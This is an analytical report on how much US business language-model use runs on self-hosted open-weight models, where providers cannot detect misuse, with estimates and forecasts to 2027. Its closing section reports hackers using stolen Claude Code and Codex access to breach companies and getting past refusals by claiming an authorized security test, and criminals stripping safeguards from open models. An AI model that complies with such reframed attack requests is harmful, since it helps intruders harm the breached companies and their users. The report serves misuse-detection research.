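| Share | 66% | 79% | 48% |

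Cloudera and Cloudian both sell products to companies that keep data on their own machines, so they benefit if customers believe that companies are leaving the cloud. Respondents may have answered honestly, but a sponsor chooses the questions and the headline. The exact wording of the questions is also hard to check. Cloudian's announcement omits it, Virtualization Review paraphrases Cloudera's, and Posey and colleagues print it only for a second, smaller survey.

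That second survey asked 162 organizations that used public cloud computing about their "experience with and plans about migrating applications or data" to their own premises or data centres. Only 6% had done so in 2020, and 14% planned to in 2021. The same research firm got 48% from the other group, a gap far too large to be chance. The organizations in that group already had data-centre space to move into, and the 48% included moves to smaller cloud companies.

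The three headline figures, 48% in 2021 and 66% and 79% in 2026, are also not good evidence of a rising trend. A 2016 survey by 451 Research, similar to its larger one, found a figure of 68%. Companies were moving workloads out of the cloud at about that rate before modern language models existed, and cloud computing kept growing.

### What a moved workload can mean

Suppose 100 companies each run 50 AI workloads in the public cloud, and 66 of them move one. In a survey, 66% of companies would report having moved AI work, although only 66 of the 5,000 workloads, or 1.3%, had moved. If each company also started two new workloads in the cloud that year, cloud use would have grown. Posey and colleagues warn against reading their 48% as a share of workloads.

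The workloads that moved may not have involved a language model answering requests. An "AI workload" can be a training run, a store of training data or a program that predicts sales. In Cloudian's survey, 79% of respondents had moved AI workloads but only 66% had any AI application in production, so at least 13% had moved something that wasn't in production, such as an experiment.

Even moving a language model may not affect who can see the prompts. If a company moves an open-weight model from rented machines at AWS to its own building, no outside company can normally read the prompts either before or after the move. If it moves a customer-service program that still calls Claude over an API, the provider sees as much as before. Providers and hosts lose the ability to detect misuse only when a company replaces their API with a model it runs itself, and none of the headline figures measures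 that change separately.

Respondents also differed in their plans. Over the next two years, 29% of Cloudera's respondents expected to spend more on the cloud, 25% to put more emphasis on mixing cloud and private machines, 24% to spend more on machines on their own premises and 22% to spend more on "edge" devices near the user. In a separate survey of 212 IT managers at organizations that use the public cloud heavily, Cloudian (2026) found that 75% had moved some workloads back from the public cloud within two years. Yet 76% still had more than half their workloads there, and about 30% were expanding their use of it.

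Cloudera's most useful result for detection is that 31% of respondents said they run AI inference in a mixture of environments, 30% in the public cloud, 22% in a private cloud and only 8% on their own premises. A private cloud consists of machines reserved for one organization, sometimes run by a contractor. These are shares of respondents, so a bank processing billions of tokens counts the same as a firm running one small model.

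### Motives and behaviour

Data control ranked first in both 2026 surveys on AI. Among Cloudera's respondents, 42% named security, governance and compliance as a main reason for changing how they store and organize data, while 35% named performance or latency, 33% dependence on a single cloud company, and 25% cost. Cloudian's respondents also cited unpredictable cloud bills and the need for fast responses. In 2021, the leading reason was employees' unauthorized use of cloud services, followed by security, and neither predictable costs nor performance made the top five.

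Organizations' practices only partly match these answers. In Cloudian's second survey, 59% worried that cloud companies would use their data for analytics or to train models, yet most respondents still kept most of their work with those companies. In Cloudian's first survey, three quarters of respondents had current or planned AI work that they thought would need or benefit from local machines for speed, but only 8% of Cloudera's respondents run inference mainly on their own premises. The samples differ, and many of Cloudian's respondents may have been describing plans or a few specialized jobs.

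Companies also choose open-weight models for reasons other than data control. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that investigators for the US House of Representatives found that American companies adopt Chinese models because they are cheap, effective and easy to customize. A company can get all of those benefits from a hosting provider, so concern about data control, though common, is a poor basis for predicting how many companies will run their own models.

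### Shares of tokens and spending

Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm, publishes the most widely quoted estimates of which models US businesses use. Its *2026: The State of Enterprise AI* (2026) uses a September survey of about 400 business decision-makers by the polling company Morning Consult. Open-weight models had 19% of usage, up from 11% a year earlier, but only 4% of spending. Menlo has invested in both Anthropic and OpenRouter, so it has an interest in how large each looks.

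Open-weight models account for 19% of tokens but only 4% of spending because they are cheaper. The Chinese news site 观察者网, in *美国企业开源模型账单，89%付给中国AI* (2026), gives Menlo's average prices as $0.13 per million tokens for open-weight models and $0.70 for closed ones. At those prices, 19 million tokens from open-weight models would cost $2.47 and 81 million from closed models would cost $56.70, so open-weight models would receive about 4% of the total. Token counts are therefore a better basis than spending for estimating how much use a provider could monitor, because spending understates the use of cheap models.

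Over the year to September, monthly tokens from open-weight models grew 22.5-fold, to about 2,900 trillion, while those from closed models grew 12.1-fold. Closed-model providers therefore had about twelve times as much traffic to monitor as a year earlier, even though their share of the total fell. Much of the open-weight use may be new work that never ran on a closed model.

Other counts give open-weight models a larger share. Databricks, a data and AI software company, offers a gateway that forwards its customers' requests to various models. *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises* (Blake, 2026) reports that open-weight models' share of the gateway's tokens rose from 7.3% in July 2026 to 30.9% in November. The data come from more than 10,000 organizations (Le Monde Informatique, *IA en entreprise : Databricks révèle l’essor des modèles ouverts et du multi-fournisseur*, 2026).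 This sample is far larger than Menlo's but includes only Databricks' customers, and a few very heavy users could account for much of the four-month jump.

The highest share is the 69.1% that Tunguz found on OpenRouter in mid-2026. Tunguz also observed that token use surges after each model launch as developers try the new model, so a single snapshot may capture a burst of testing. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) cites an earlier estimate by the economists Demirer, Fradkin, Tadelis and Peng that open-weight models accounted for about 48% of OpenRouter's tokens but only about 15% of the dollars spent there.

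OpenRouter is also small compared with the market. According to *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026), it handled 164 trillion tokens a week by October 2026, which is about 710 trillion a month. If Menlo's 2,900 trillion open-weight tokens are 19% of the total, the total is about 15,300 trillion, and OpenRouter's traffic equals about 5% of it.

| Source | Whose use | Open-weight share of tokens | Open-weight share of spending |
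|---|---|---|---|
| Menlo Ventures, September 2026 | US businesses | 19% | 4% |
| Databricks, November 2026 | Customers using its gateway | 30.9% | – |
| Demirer and colleagues, 2025 | OpenRouter users | About 48% | About 15% |
| Tunguz, mid-2026 | OpenRouter users | 69.1% | – |

Mozilla, the organization behind the Firefox browser, estimates that open models account for about a third of "real-world AI usage" and 4% of revenue. Carey's *Mozilla Report* lists the sources as a survey of 1,494 developers and an OpenRouter dataset. The usage share may therefore largely reflect OpenRouter's unusual users, which would make it weak support for Databricks' similar figure of 30.9%.

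### Three providers and 88%

Articles about AI often state that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google hold 88% of US business use. The figure comes from *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* (Tully, Redfern and colleagues, 2025), Menlo's previous annual report, which drew on 495 US decision-makers. The total combines 40% for Anthropic, 27% for OpenAI and 21% for Google. The report calls it a share of API usage, but according to a footnote, the shares approximate dollars spent.

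The figure is also out of date. Menlo Ventures now gives Anthropic 55% of business spending on APIs, OpenAI 31% and Google 9%. Their combined share of spending rose seven points to 95% in roughly the same year that open-weight models' share of usage rose eight points. The three companies' share of tokens can't be close to 95% if open-weight models process 19% of them.

*Leaders, Gainers and Unexpected Winners in the Enterprise AI Arms Race*, from another venture capital firm, a16z, put OpenAI in the lead instead, with about 56% of business spending, roughly twice its share in Menlo's 2025 report. Both firms found that closed providers dominated, but their figures for OpenAI differ so much that an error of several points in the share of open-weight models would not be surprising.

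Neither 88% nor 95% measures how many companies have stopped using APIs. A company that runs its own model pays for chips, electricity and staff, none of which is API spending. If half of all companies began self-hosting, the three providers could still hold 95% of the remaining API market.

### Airbnb, DoorDash and Cursor

On November 20, the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China published an investigation into Chinese AI models. They found that American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely, but much of this use is hard to track. A company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and put it inside another product without telling anyone where it came from.

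The committees examined three companies in detail, including Airbnb, which runs customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on machines in the United States. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) adds that a service provider owns the machines. Each day, one model handles about 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts, and another summarizes about 250,000 support cases and calls. If each exchange or summary took 5,000 tokens, the total would be about 50 billion tokens a month, or less than 0.002% of Menlo's count for open-weight models. So a well-known company can rely on open-weight models every day and barely affect the national figures.

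DoorDash, the food delivery company, had deployed 25 families of Chinese models, counting only those that cost it $5,000 or more to run. At November's median rental price, $5,000 pays for one B200 chip for about 26 days, so some of the 25 may be used only in small projects. DoorDash said it could replace most of them almost immediately. One model, built into a larger system, could take six months to replace.

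Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on a base model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The public learned this only when an independent developer identified the base model. Customers send their requests to Anysphere's service, so Anysphere can monitor them even though Moonshot can't.

Airbnb and DoorDash had not paid any Chinese developer. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) notes that spending figures can therefore be a poor measure of how widely companies use these models. The committees call their three cases illustrative, and the cases show that a provider can become unable to see a large company's use without any public sign. But the committees were studying dependence on China, not the detection of misuse. In Airbnb's case, it matters whether the service provider processes the prompts itself or only rents out machines,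 but the published accounts don't make this clear.

### Hosts or private machines

Most of the open-weight use in the traffic counts passes through another company's service. Databricks and OpenRouter count only requests that go through their own systems, and Menlo's market shares are based on API use. The rise in open-weight use from 7.3% to 30.9% on Databricks' gateway is therefore evidence that customers are leaving closed models, but it doesn't show that they are leaving every company that could monitor them.

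The models that businesses choose also suggest that they pay hosting companies to run them. Kimi, the model family from Moonshot AI, accounts for 61% of US business spending on open-weight models, 观察者网 reports, and its Kimi K3 needs at least 64 chips. Few companies would run that themselves. But spending data overrepresent models that people pay others to run. A small Qwen model on a company's own server might process many tokens without appearing in the data.

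According to Menlo, 10% of AI developers gave an existing model further training in 2026, up from 6% in 2025, and 91% of those who did relied on an outside partner. If most companies need help adapting a model, many probably also want help running it. But a company can hire a partner for the training and then run the model itself, or self-host a standard model that needs no further training.

### What nobody counts

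No public source measures how many tokens people process on their own servers, laptops and phones, or on machines they rent to run a model themselves. Outsiders cannot count some of this use. The House committees found a Chinese military project that called for models from four developers to run on a network cut off from the internet. Scans can find private servers left exposed to the internet, but not properly protected ones.

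Download counts are reasonable evidence of which models developers are interested in, and a sudden rise for one model can show that it is spreading. According to the House report, Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads over the past year on the leading site for open-weight models. But download counts do not show how much anyone uses a model. A test system that fetches a fresh copy 50 times a day produces about 1,500 downloads a month and may answer almost no real requests. A host can download the same model once and use it to serve thousands of customers, and an operator can copy the file to a hundred machines without visiting the site again. For its own review in March, Hugging Face (2026) combined many measures of activity instead of relying on one.

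Personal computers probably account for very few tokens. Suppose a million people each ran a model at home for an hour a day at 16 tokens per second, about the speed of two small office PCs working together. They would generate about 1.7 trillion tokens a month, or 0.01% of the total implied by Menlo's figures. Counting ten times as many input tokens would raise the share to only about 0.1%. But a million people would still matter for misuse detection, because a fraudster can write thousands of convincing letters with a tiny share of the world's tokens.

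### A range for late 2026

The best available estimate is that self-hosting accounts for about 5% of the language model tokens US businesses use, with a plausible range of 2% to 13%. The estimate is based on the open-weight shares found by Menlo (19%) and Databricks (31%), and it treats that use as going through hosts. It excludes OpenRouter's 69% because that figure is too unrepresentative.

The estimate then adds self-hosted use, based on judgement. It assumes that self-hosted machines process between a tenth and a half as many tokens as hosts do, most likely a fifth. A low figure is plausible because hosts are usually cheaper and the most popular open-weight models are very large. The figure could be higher because companies with steady, heavy workloads have the best reasons to self-host and generate the most tokens.

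The middle estimate starts with 100 tokens of counted traffic, of which 25 go to open-weight models through hosts and 75 to closed models. Self-hosted machines add 5 tokens, a fifth of the hosted open-weight traffic, for a total of 105. The table gives the resulting shares and the lowest and highest shares that the assumptions allow.

| Where the tokens go | Lowest | Best estimate | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
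| Closed models, from a provider or cloud company | 60% | 71% | 80% |
| Open-weight models served by a host | 17% | 24% | 30% |
| Self-hosted open-weight models | 2% | 5% | 13% |

The best estimate is that providers of closed models and the cloud companies that resell them cannot see about 29% of business use, but hosts could inspect most of it. If Menlo's respondents included some self-hosted use in their answers, the estimate of the hosts' share would be slightly too high.

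A 5% share would be roughly 765 trillion tokens a month. About 26,000 B200 chips could process that if they ran gpt-oss-120b at a quarter of their capacity. Larger models would need several times as many chips. American businesses could plausibly own or rent that many between them, but this estimate doesn't show that they do.

A survey could narrow the range considerably by asking companies what share of last month's language-model tokens they processed on machines where no outside company could read the prompts, rather than asking whether they had moved any workload. Many companies could answer from their own logs and API bills.

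## Forecasting the move to open-weight models

Sorting AI work by job helps forecast how use will shift between closed models, hosts and self-hosting, because a company can have good reasons to self-host one job and use a provider for another.

### Sorting work by ability, volume and data

Where a job is likely to run depends mainly on how capable a model it needs, how steady its volume is and how sensitive its data are. A forecaster can put each job through four tests, in this order:

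1. If no outside company may process the data, the organization has to self-host, even if that means using a weaker model.
2. If only the newest closed models can do the job, it goes to a provider.
3. If an open-weight model is good enough and the work would keep a machine busy enough to break even, the organization self-hosts.
4. Any other job goes to a host or to a provider's cheaper model, whichever costs less.

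The table applies these tests to an invented insurance company.

| Job | Model needed | Volume | Who may process the data | Where it runs | Share of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting old claims software | Newest closed model | Bursts | Any company under contract | Provider | 55% |
| Answering customers | Large open-weight model | Daytime peaks | Any company under contract | Host | 20% |
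| Sorting scanned claims | Small open-weight model | Steady, day and night | Any company under contract | Self-hosting | 15% |
| Employees' occasional questions | Large open-weight model | Irregular | Any company under contract | Provider's cheaper model | 9% |
| Fraud files on an isolated network | Best model that fits | Low | Only the insurer | Self-hosting | 1% |

Two of the five jobs go to self-hosting, but they account for only 16% of the tokens. The software work could move to a host once an open-weight model can do it, and the scanned claims could move to a host if hardware became much more expensive.

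### How far behind open-weight models are

Forecasters usually express the gap in ability as a lag, the time since a closed model first reached the best open-weight model's current score. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated the lag from a general index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The research organization Epoch AI uses its own index. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the length of software tasks models can finish.

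Others have measured models' skill at cyberattacks. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports test results that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published in July 2026. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry used a cyber version of Epoch AI's index to place GLM-5.3, a newer Chinese model.

| Ability | Measured by | Open-weight model | Lag |
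|---|---|---|---|
| General, December 2026 | Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro (China) | 93 days |
| General, December 2026 | Raschka | Amazon's Ergo (US) | 177 days |
| General, January–May 2026 | Epoch AI | The best at each date | 4 months on average |
| Length of software tasks, September 2026 | Mozilla | The best available | About 4.4 months |
| Cyberattacks, July 2026 | AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
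| Cyberattacks, later in 2026 | Barry | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, and GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. On a simulated company network, where a full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before it. AISI had found lags of six to ten months through most of 2025, so the gap had narrowed. But AISI warned against using the result to predict whether open-weight models would match the large jump that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April, or to draw conclusions about other abilities.

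Evidence since then is mixed. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (September 2026) that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits on its own, five months after Mythos Preview became the first model to do so. They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM's developer. The Decoder described a joint British and American test in which Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading US models by a wide margin.

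The lag also depends on when it is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4 and 93 days behind on December 3, only because 29 days had passed. Launch-day figures therefore understate the lag of open-weight models. A short lag can also hide a large difference in ability. In June, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found GLM-5.2 only 3.4 months behind on Artificial Analysis' main index, with a score of 51, but Claude Fable 5 had just reached 60.

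Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, divide the history of language models into three eras and find that the time open-weight models need to catch up with an era's first leading closed model has halved with each era. Catching up took 8.5 months for reasoning models and about five to six months for agents, which carry out long tasks with tools. By Mozilla's figures, the length of task that open-weight models can finish doubles every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models. If both rates held, open-weight models would catch up in about 11 months.

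A similar projection has already failed. In *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, Dborin (2026) extended a trend line until the lag reached zero on that date. Raschka measured a lag of 93 days that day. Dborin had also reported that the average lag across 18 separate benchmarks stayed just under five months throughout, which was a good reason to doubt the line. In Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the average lag rose from three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026. A lag of three to six months through 2027 is a safer assumption than parity.

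### Small models and dearer memory

Self-hosting spreads more easily when a useful model runs on a machine people already own. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that one high-end gaming card could run models as good as the best closed models from 6 to 12 months earlier. It added that developers often tune small models to particular benchmarks, so the lag may be longer in real work. The lag is probably longer for harder work. *The Desktop Frontier* (Osman, 2026) predicted that a single RTX 5090 would match GLM-5.2 in about 18 months, roughly two years after a closed model reached that level.

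Many jobs do not need that much ability. *Intelligence per Watt* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan et al., 2025) tested more than 20 small models on about a million single questions and found that the best one handled about 71%, up from 23% two years earlier. The headline figure of 88.7% assumes that each question goes to the best small model for it. For the chat questions, the paper compared the small models' answers with those of a larger open-weight model, which is an easier test than comparing them with answers from the best closed models. Results on single questions are also weak evidence of how well small models handle long programming tasks.

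Memory is the main constraint. The model that handled 71%, gpt-oss-120b, fits on an Apple computer with 128 gigabytes of memory, far more than an ordinary office PC has. The much smaller Qwen3-14B handled 60%. In *Qwen 3.8 27B is excellent, but it defaults to wildly overthinking things*, Willison (2026) ran a 17-gigabyte version of a newer model on a laptop and liked the results, but at the default setting the model took 21 minutes to produce one drawing. Mozilla found that limiting the choice to models that run on one server lowers the score on Artificial Analysis' index by ten points, and limiting it to models that run on a single graphics processor lowers it by 23.

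Memory has become much more expensive. Evertiq (2026) reported a forecast by the research firm TrendForce that contract prices for PC memory would more than double in the first quarter of 2026, and that server memory prices would rise by about 90%. TrendForce (2026) cited a Korean report that manufacturers expected further increases every quarter through 2027. IDC (2025), a market research firm, warned that chipmakers might be permanently shifting production towards memory for AI data centres.

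Hosts pay these prices too, since more expensive memory also raises the cost of data-centre servers, as Deloitte notes. But the shortage favours hosts over new operators, because a host can spread the increase over more tokens. Suppose higher memory prices add $1,000 a month to the cost of a machine that can process 100 billion tokens a month. A host that keeps it 60% busy pays an extra 1.7 cents per million tokens, while a company that keeps it 15% busy pays an extra 6.7 cents.

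Cheaper chips may not help new operators soon. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* that the AI computing capacity added each quarter doubles about every nine months. But demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than supply, according to the June 2026 issue of *The Epoch Brief*.

### Who will keep publishing weights

Any move to open-weight models depends on a few developers continuing to release them, and most of the leading developers are Chinese. Mozilla found that eight of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter in August had open weights, and Chinese companies had built seven of those eight. A developer can stop releasing weights without a government order. Alibaba, for example, did not release the weights of Qwen 3.7-Plus, one of its strongest models.

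Amazon released the weights of Ergo on December 1, giving American companies a domestic alternative to Chinese models. But Ergo is about six months behind the best closed models, while the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro is only about three months behind. If US law barred companies from using Chinese models, the gap between the best open model they could use and the best closed models would roughly double. A rule that covered only government contractors would have the same effect on far fewer companies. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban on open models in the summer and decided against it, but the House committees' November investigation of Chinese models has kept the issue under discussion.

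A ban could also backfire by moving some of the work from hosts to private machines, where it is harder to see. American hosts would have to comply openly, while a company could keep a renamed copy on its own machines with little chance that anyone would notice.

If China stopped its developers from publishing new weights, existing copies would still work, so companies could keep using them for the jobs they already do. The best Chinese open-weight model would fall another month behind newer models each month, until another open-weight model overtook it. By Raschka's figures, American open-weight developers are about three months behind Chinese ones, so the setback might last only that long if Amazon or another American company keeps publishing models at the same pace.

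### Three versions for the end of 2027

A forecast for US businesses needs four assumptions: the share of work that no outside company may process, the share of the remaining work that an open-weight model could do, how often customers choose one for that work, and how much of that open-weight use they self-host.

> Self-hosted share = isolated work + (1 − isolated work) × suitable × chosen × self-hosted

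| | Late 2026 | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated: no outside company may process it | 1% | 1% | 1% | 3% |
| Suitable: an open-weight model could do it | 70% | 60% | 75% | 85% |
| Chosen: customers use an open-weight model for suitable work | 40% | 35% | 50% | 70% |
| Self-hosted: customers run the chosen model themselves | 15% | 10% | 20% | 35% |
| *Result: closed models* | 71% | 78% | 62% | 39% |
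| *Result: hosts* | 24% | 19% | 30% | 38% |
| *Result: self-hosting* | 5% | 3% | 8% | 23% |

In the middle version, 99% × 75% × 50%, or about 37% of all tokens, go to open-weight models by choice. Customers self-host a fifth of those, or 7.4% of all tokens, and the isolated work brings the self-hosted share to 8.4%. Open-weight models' combined share rises from 29% to 38%, close to the eight-point gain that Menlo Ventures measured over the past year.

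The assumptions are judgements. The values for late 2026 reproduce the current estimate, but other values would too. Traffic counts measure how much work runs on open-weight models but not how much more could run on them.

In the low version, providers keep their lead, and there is a good case for this. Cloutier and colleagues found that a closed model jumped ahead at the start of every era, and another jump would leave open-weight models unsuitable for many new jobs. Benchmarks may also exaggerate how close open-weight models are to closed ones. Kimi K3 scored higher than Claude Fable 5 on the mix of tests that Cloutier and colleagues chose, but they still prefer Fable for their daily work. On expert office work, Mozilla puts Fable 92 Elo points ahead of Kimi K3, which means graders would prefer Fable's work about 63% of the time. On a test of finding scattered facts in very long documents,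 Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% and DeepSeek V4-Pro scored 41%.

Better open-weight models would still face other obstacles. In Mozilla's survey of 1,411 developers, 27% named the cost of computing as a challenge with open models, 26% named security or compliance, and 24% named maintenance, while only 17% said the models were not good enough. Mozilla also found that open models reach production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones, which is more convincing because Mozilla favours open models.

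The best argument for expecting a large move is that open-weight models can be good enough without catching up to closed models, and can be far cheaper. On cyber tasks that both models solved every time, AISI paid $15.17 per task for Claude Opus 4.6 and an estimated $6.12 for GLM-5.2. In another pairing, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. DeepSeek raised its output prices in August to as much as 4.6 times their previous level, but a task would cost only $1.29 even if the whole bill had risen that much. As companies turn experiments into routine work, more of their usage may also become steady enough to self-host.

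The evidence for a large move to hosts is much stronger than for a large move to self-hosting. Cloutier and colleagues report that one host, Fireworks, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day. That is about 1,200 trillion a month, or about 40% of Menlo's count of open-weight tokens for all US businesses, although some of Fireworks' customers are not American. The high version of the forecast needs both moves at once, and more expensive memory makes the move to self-hosting harder.

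### What changes the forecast most

The next table starts from the middle version and moves one assumption at a time from its low value to its high value.

| Assumption changed | Closed models' share | Self-hosted share |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated, 1% to 3% | 62% to 61% | 8% to 10% |
| Suitable, 60% to 85% | 69% to 57% | 7% to 9% |
| Chosen, 35% to 70% | 73% to 47% | 6% to 11% |
| Self-hosted, 10% to 35% | 62% throughout | 5% to 14% |

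The self-hosted share depends most on how much of their open-weight work customers run themselves. Closed models' share depends most on how often customers choose an open-weight model when one would be good enough. The capability lag affects the forecast mainly by changing the share of work that open-weight models can do, which changes the self-hosted share by less than three percentage points. Hardware prices and hosts' prices therefore deserve more attention than monthly changes in benchmark scores from someone worried about lost visibility.

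### Common mistakes

Forecasting how much work will move to open-weight models requires knowing how quickly customers find harder work, as well as how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. Suppose companies have 100 jobs, 30 of which need a closed model, and the lag stays at four months. Four months later, open-weight models can do all 30. If companies have meanwhile found 60 new jobs that only the latest closed models can do, 60 of their 160 jobs, or 38%, need a closed model. If they have found only ten, the share is ten of 110, or 9%.

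Shares can also mislead when the total is growing. If businesses used only twice as many tokens at the end of 2027 as they do now, closed models would handle about 10% more traffic than today, even in the high version. Self-hosted traffic would be about nine times today's level.

Another mistake, counting all open-weight use as self-hosting, would put the self-hosted share at 38% instead of 8% in the middle version.

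Many companies use both open and closed models, so forecasts that assign each company to one type also go wrong. In Mozilla's survey, 50% of developers used both, 29% used only open models and 21% used only closed ones. Software called a router can send each request to the cheapest model likely to handle it. Saad-Falcon and colleagues estimate that routing between local and cloud models would cut costs by 60–80% compared with using only the cloud.

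Suppose a router keeps 90 of every 100 requests on the company's own machine and sends the ten hardest to a provider. If an easy request takes 1,000 tokens and a hard one takes 50,000, the company self-hosts 90% of its requests but only about 15% of its tokens. The provider still handles most of the text, but it can't see the 90 requests that might show what the other ten were for.

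## Where misuse takes place now

US businesses process about 5% of their tokens on models they run themselves, but the share of misuse on such models could be much higher or lower. Wrongdoers choose models for different reasons than companies do, and their reasons vary with the harm they intend.

### How a wrongdoer chooses a model

The cost of self-hosting for a company depends mostly on how busy it can keep the machine, but this hardly matters to most wrongdoers. A fraudster who wants 10,000 different letters of 500 tokens each could get them for about $3 from a host that charges $0.60 per million output tokens. A home computer that generates 16 tokens per second would take about three and a half days and use a little electricity. One successful fraud would cover either cost many times over, even if the computer then sat idle for a month.

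Some wrongdoers don't pay for the AI models they use. Cisco Talos, the threat research group of the networking company Cisco, studied logs and other files that hackers had accidentally left exposed online. According to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026), some of the hackers appeared to be using AI accounts and API keys stolen from companies. A hacker with a stolen key can use a very strong model for free, and any account the provider closes in response belongs to the victim.

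However, Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* (2026), a security company's study of criminal forums, found that forum users wanted self-hosted models to avoid moderation, account bans and loss of privacy.

An invented example shows how these motives interact. Suppose a fraudster would make $1,000 a month more with a closed model than with a weaker model he runs at home, but using the closed model under his own name brings a 2% chance each month that the provider's records lead to his arrest. If he would pay $100,000 to avoid arrest, that risk costs him $2,000 a month, so he does better with the weaker model. With a stolen account, the chance might fall to 0.5% and the cost of the risk to $500, so the closed model becomes the better choice.

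The quality of model that a wrongdoer needs also varies. The ratings in this table are judgements.

| Misuse | Model needed | Cost of a ban or of being traced |
|---|---|---|
| Scam letters and fake news posts | A small open-weight model | Low; a new account is often enough |
| Break-ins through known software flaws | A good open-weight model | Moderate, but lower with a stolen account |
| Break-ins through newly discovered flaws | The best available | Moderate, but lower with a stolen account |
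| Sexual images of children | An open-weight image model | Very high |
| Biological weapons | Unknown | Very high |

An operator can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, so a weaker model that always complies may be more useful to a criminal than a stronger one that refuses. Developers can respond by leaving out the dangerous ability. ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026) reports that Moonshot AI removed cyber-related data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro but kept its general coding skills. Adding knowledge a model never had is harder than removing a refusal. But older Kimi models are still in circulation, and general coding skills also help intruders.

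### One hacker and 14 companies

A hacker who broke into at least 14 companies used closed models, although he had obvious reasons to avoid them. He ran the programming tools Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex on a server he had taken over. The server's owner discovered him, downloaded his working directory and gave it to the security researchers at OALABS Research. Their report, *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies*, draws on more than 1,000 recovered sessions.

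The hacker had stolen his access to Claude. On February 2, 2026, someone broke into a server where a software developer used Claude for website design and other harmless projects. Two weeks later, the whole installation was on a machine the hacker controlled and, judging by the logs, both he and the developer were using it. His folders also held other people's copies of Claude, so he probably stole access routinely, according to Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026).

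He often typed only a vague instruction, such as "recon this", and left Claude to find weak points, write the attack code and collect the data. In all those sessions, Claude blocked only nine requests and Codex one, mostly when he asked how to make money from what he had stolen. He got past most of the blocks by rewording the request as part of an authorized security test. The logs contain no proof that he made any money.

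All of these requests passed through Anthropic or OpenAI, but the researchers learned of the case from the server's owner. The hacker also seems to have worried little about being traced, since he asked Claude to improve a CV that gave his full name. With free access and so few refusals, he had little reason to set up his own model.

The hacker used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, but he could probably have done much the same with an open-weight model. OALABS Research suggests that a less restricted model such as Kimi would be enough. By July, the UK AI Security Institute had found that the open-weight GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5 on a simulated company network.

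*Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) goes further and argues that the hacker could now easily automate his attacks to the same degree with Qwen 3.6 on a local machine. This is more doubtful, because a hacker who gives vague instructions needs a model that can work out the missing details, and Qwen 3.6 solved 37% of imec's programming tasks, against 63% for GLM-5.2. GLM-5.2 is far too large for a home computer, although he could have bought access from a company that hosts it.

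### Closed and self-hosted models in cybercrime

At the start of 2026, criminals talked about self-hosting more than they succeeded at it. Check Point Research found forum members of every skill level trying models stripped of their safeguards, asking them for ransomware and phishing kits, and complaining about the results. Cost estimates ranged from $5,000 to $50,000, with three to 12 months of training. One seller of attack tools called local models "more of a burden than something productive". The developers of RAPTOR, a legitimate security tool, found in a test that commercial models reliably wrote attack code that compiled, at about three cents per software flaw, while local models' code was often broken.

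This evidence is already dated. The unrestricted models that Check Point Research names are from 2023, as is GPT-4, one of the commercial models in the RAPTOR test. By September 2026, the open-weight GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits on its own. A gang that extorts companies could also afford about $1,500 a day to rent the chips for a large model such as GLM-5.2.

Closed models still dominated the logs that Cisco Talos published in August. The researchers found hackers of all skill levels, from a novice who was building tools to flood websites with traffic, to the makers of a toolkit that could carry out a break-in unattended. Simply claiming to have permission was usually enough to get past the safeguards.

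One Spanish-speaking hacker did switch to a model without safeguards, after spending a long time arguing with one that refused to help him attack small apps that run inside the messaging service Telegram. The second model did the work quickly, and in at least one case his AI agent copied an app's database, with records of more than 1,300 users. Talos does not say whether he ran the second model himself or used it through a host.

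The same uncertainty affects reports about Chinese hackers. Bloomberg's *China's Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026) reports that state-affiliated groups have more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI for routine tasks and malware development. *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits* (Poireault, 2026) describes a Chinese-speaking attacker who used DeepSeek's models against Asian organizations. DeepSeek publishes its weights but also sells access over an API. It could have read these attackers' prompts if they used the API, but no outsider could have if they ran the models themselves.

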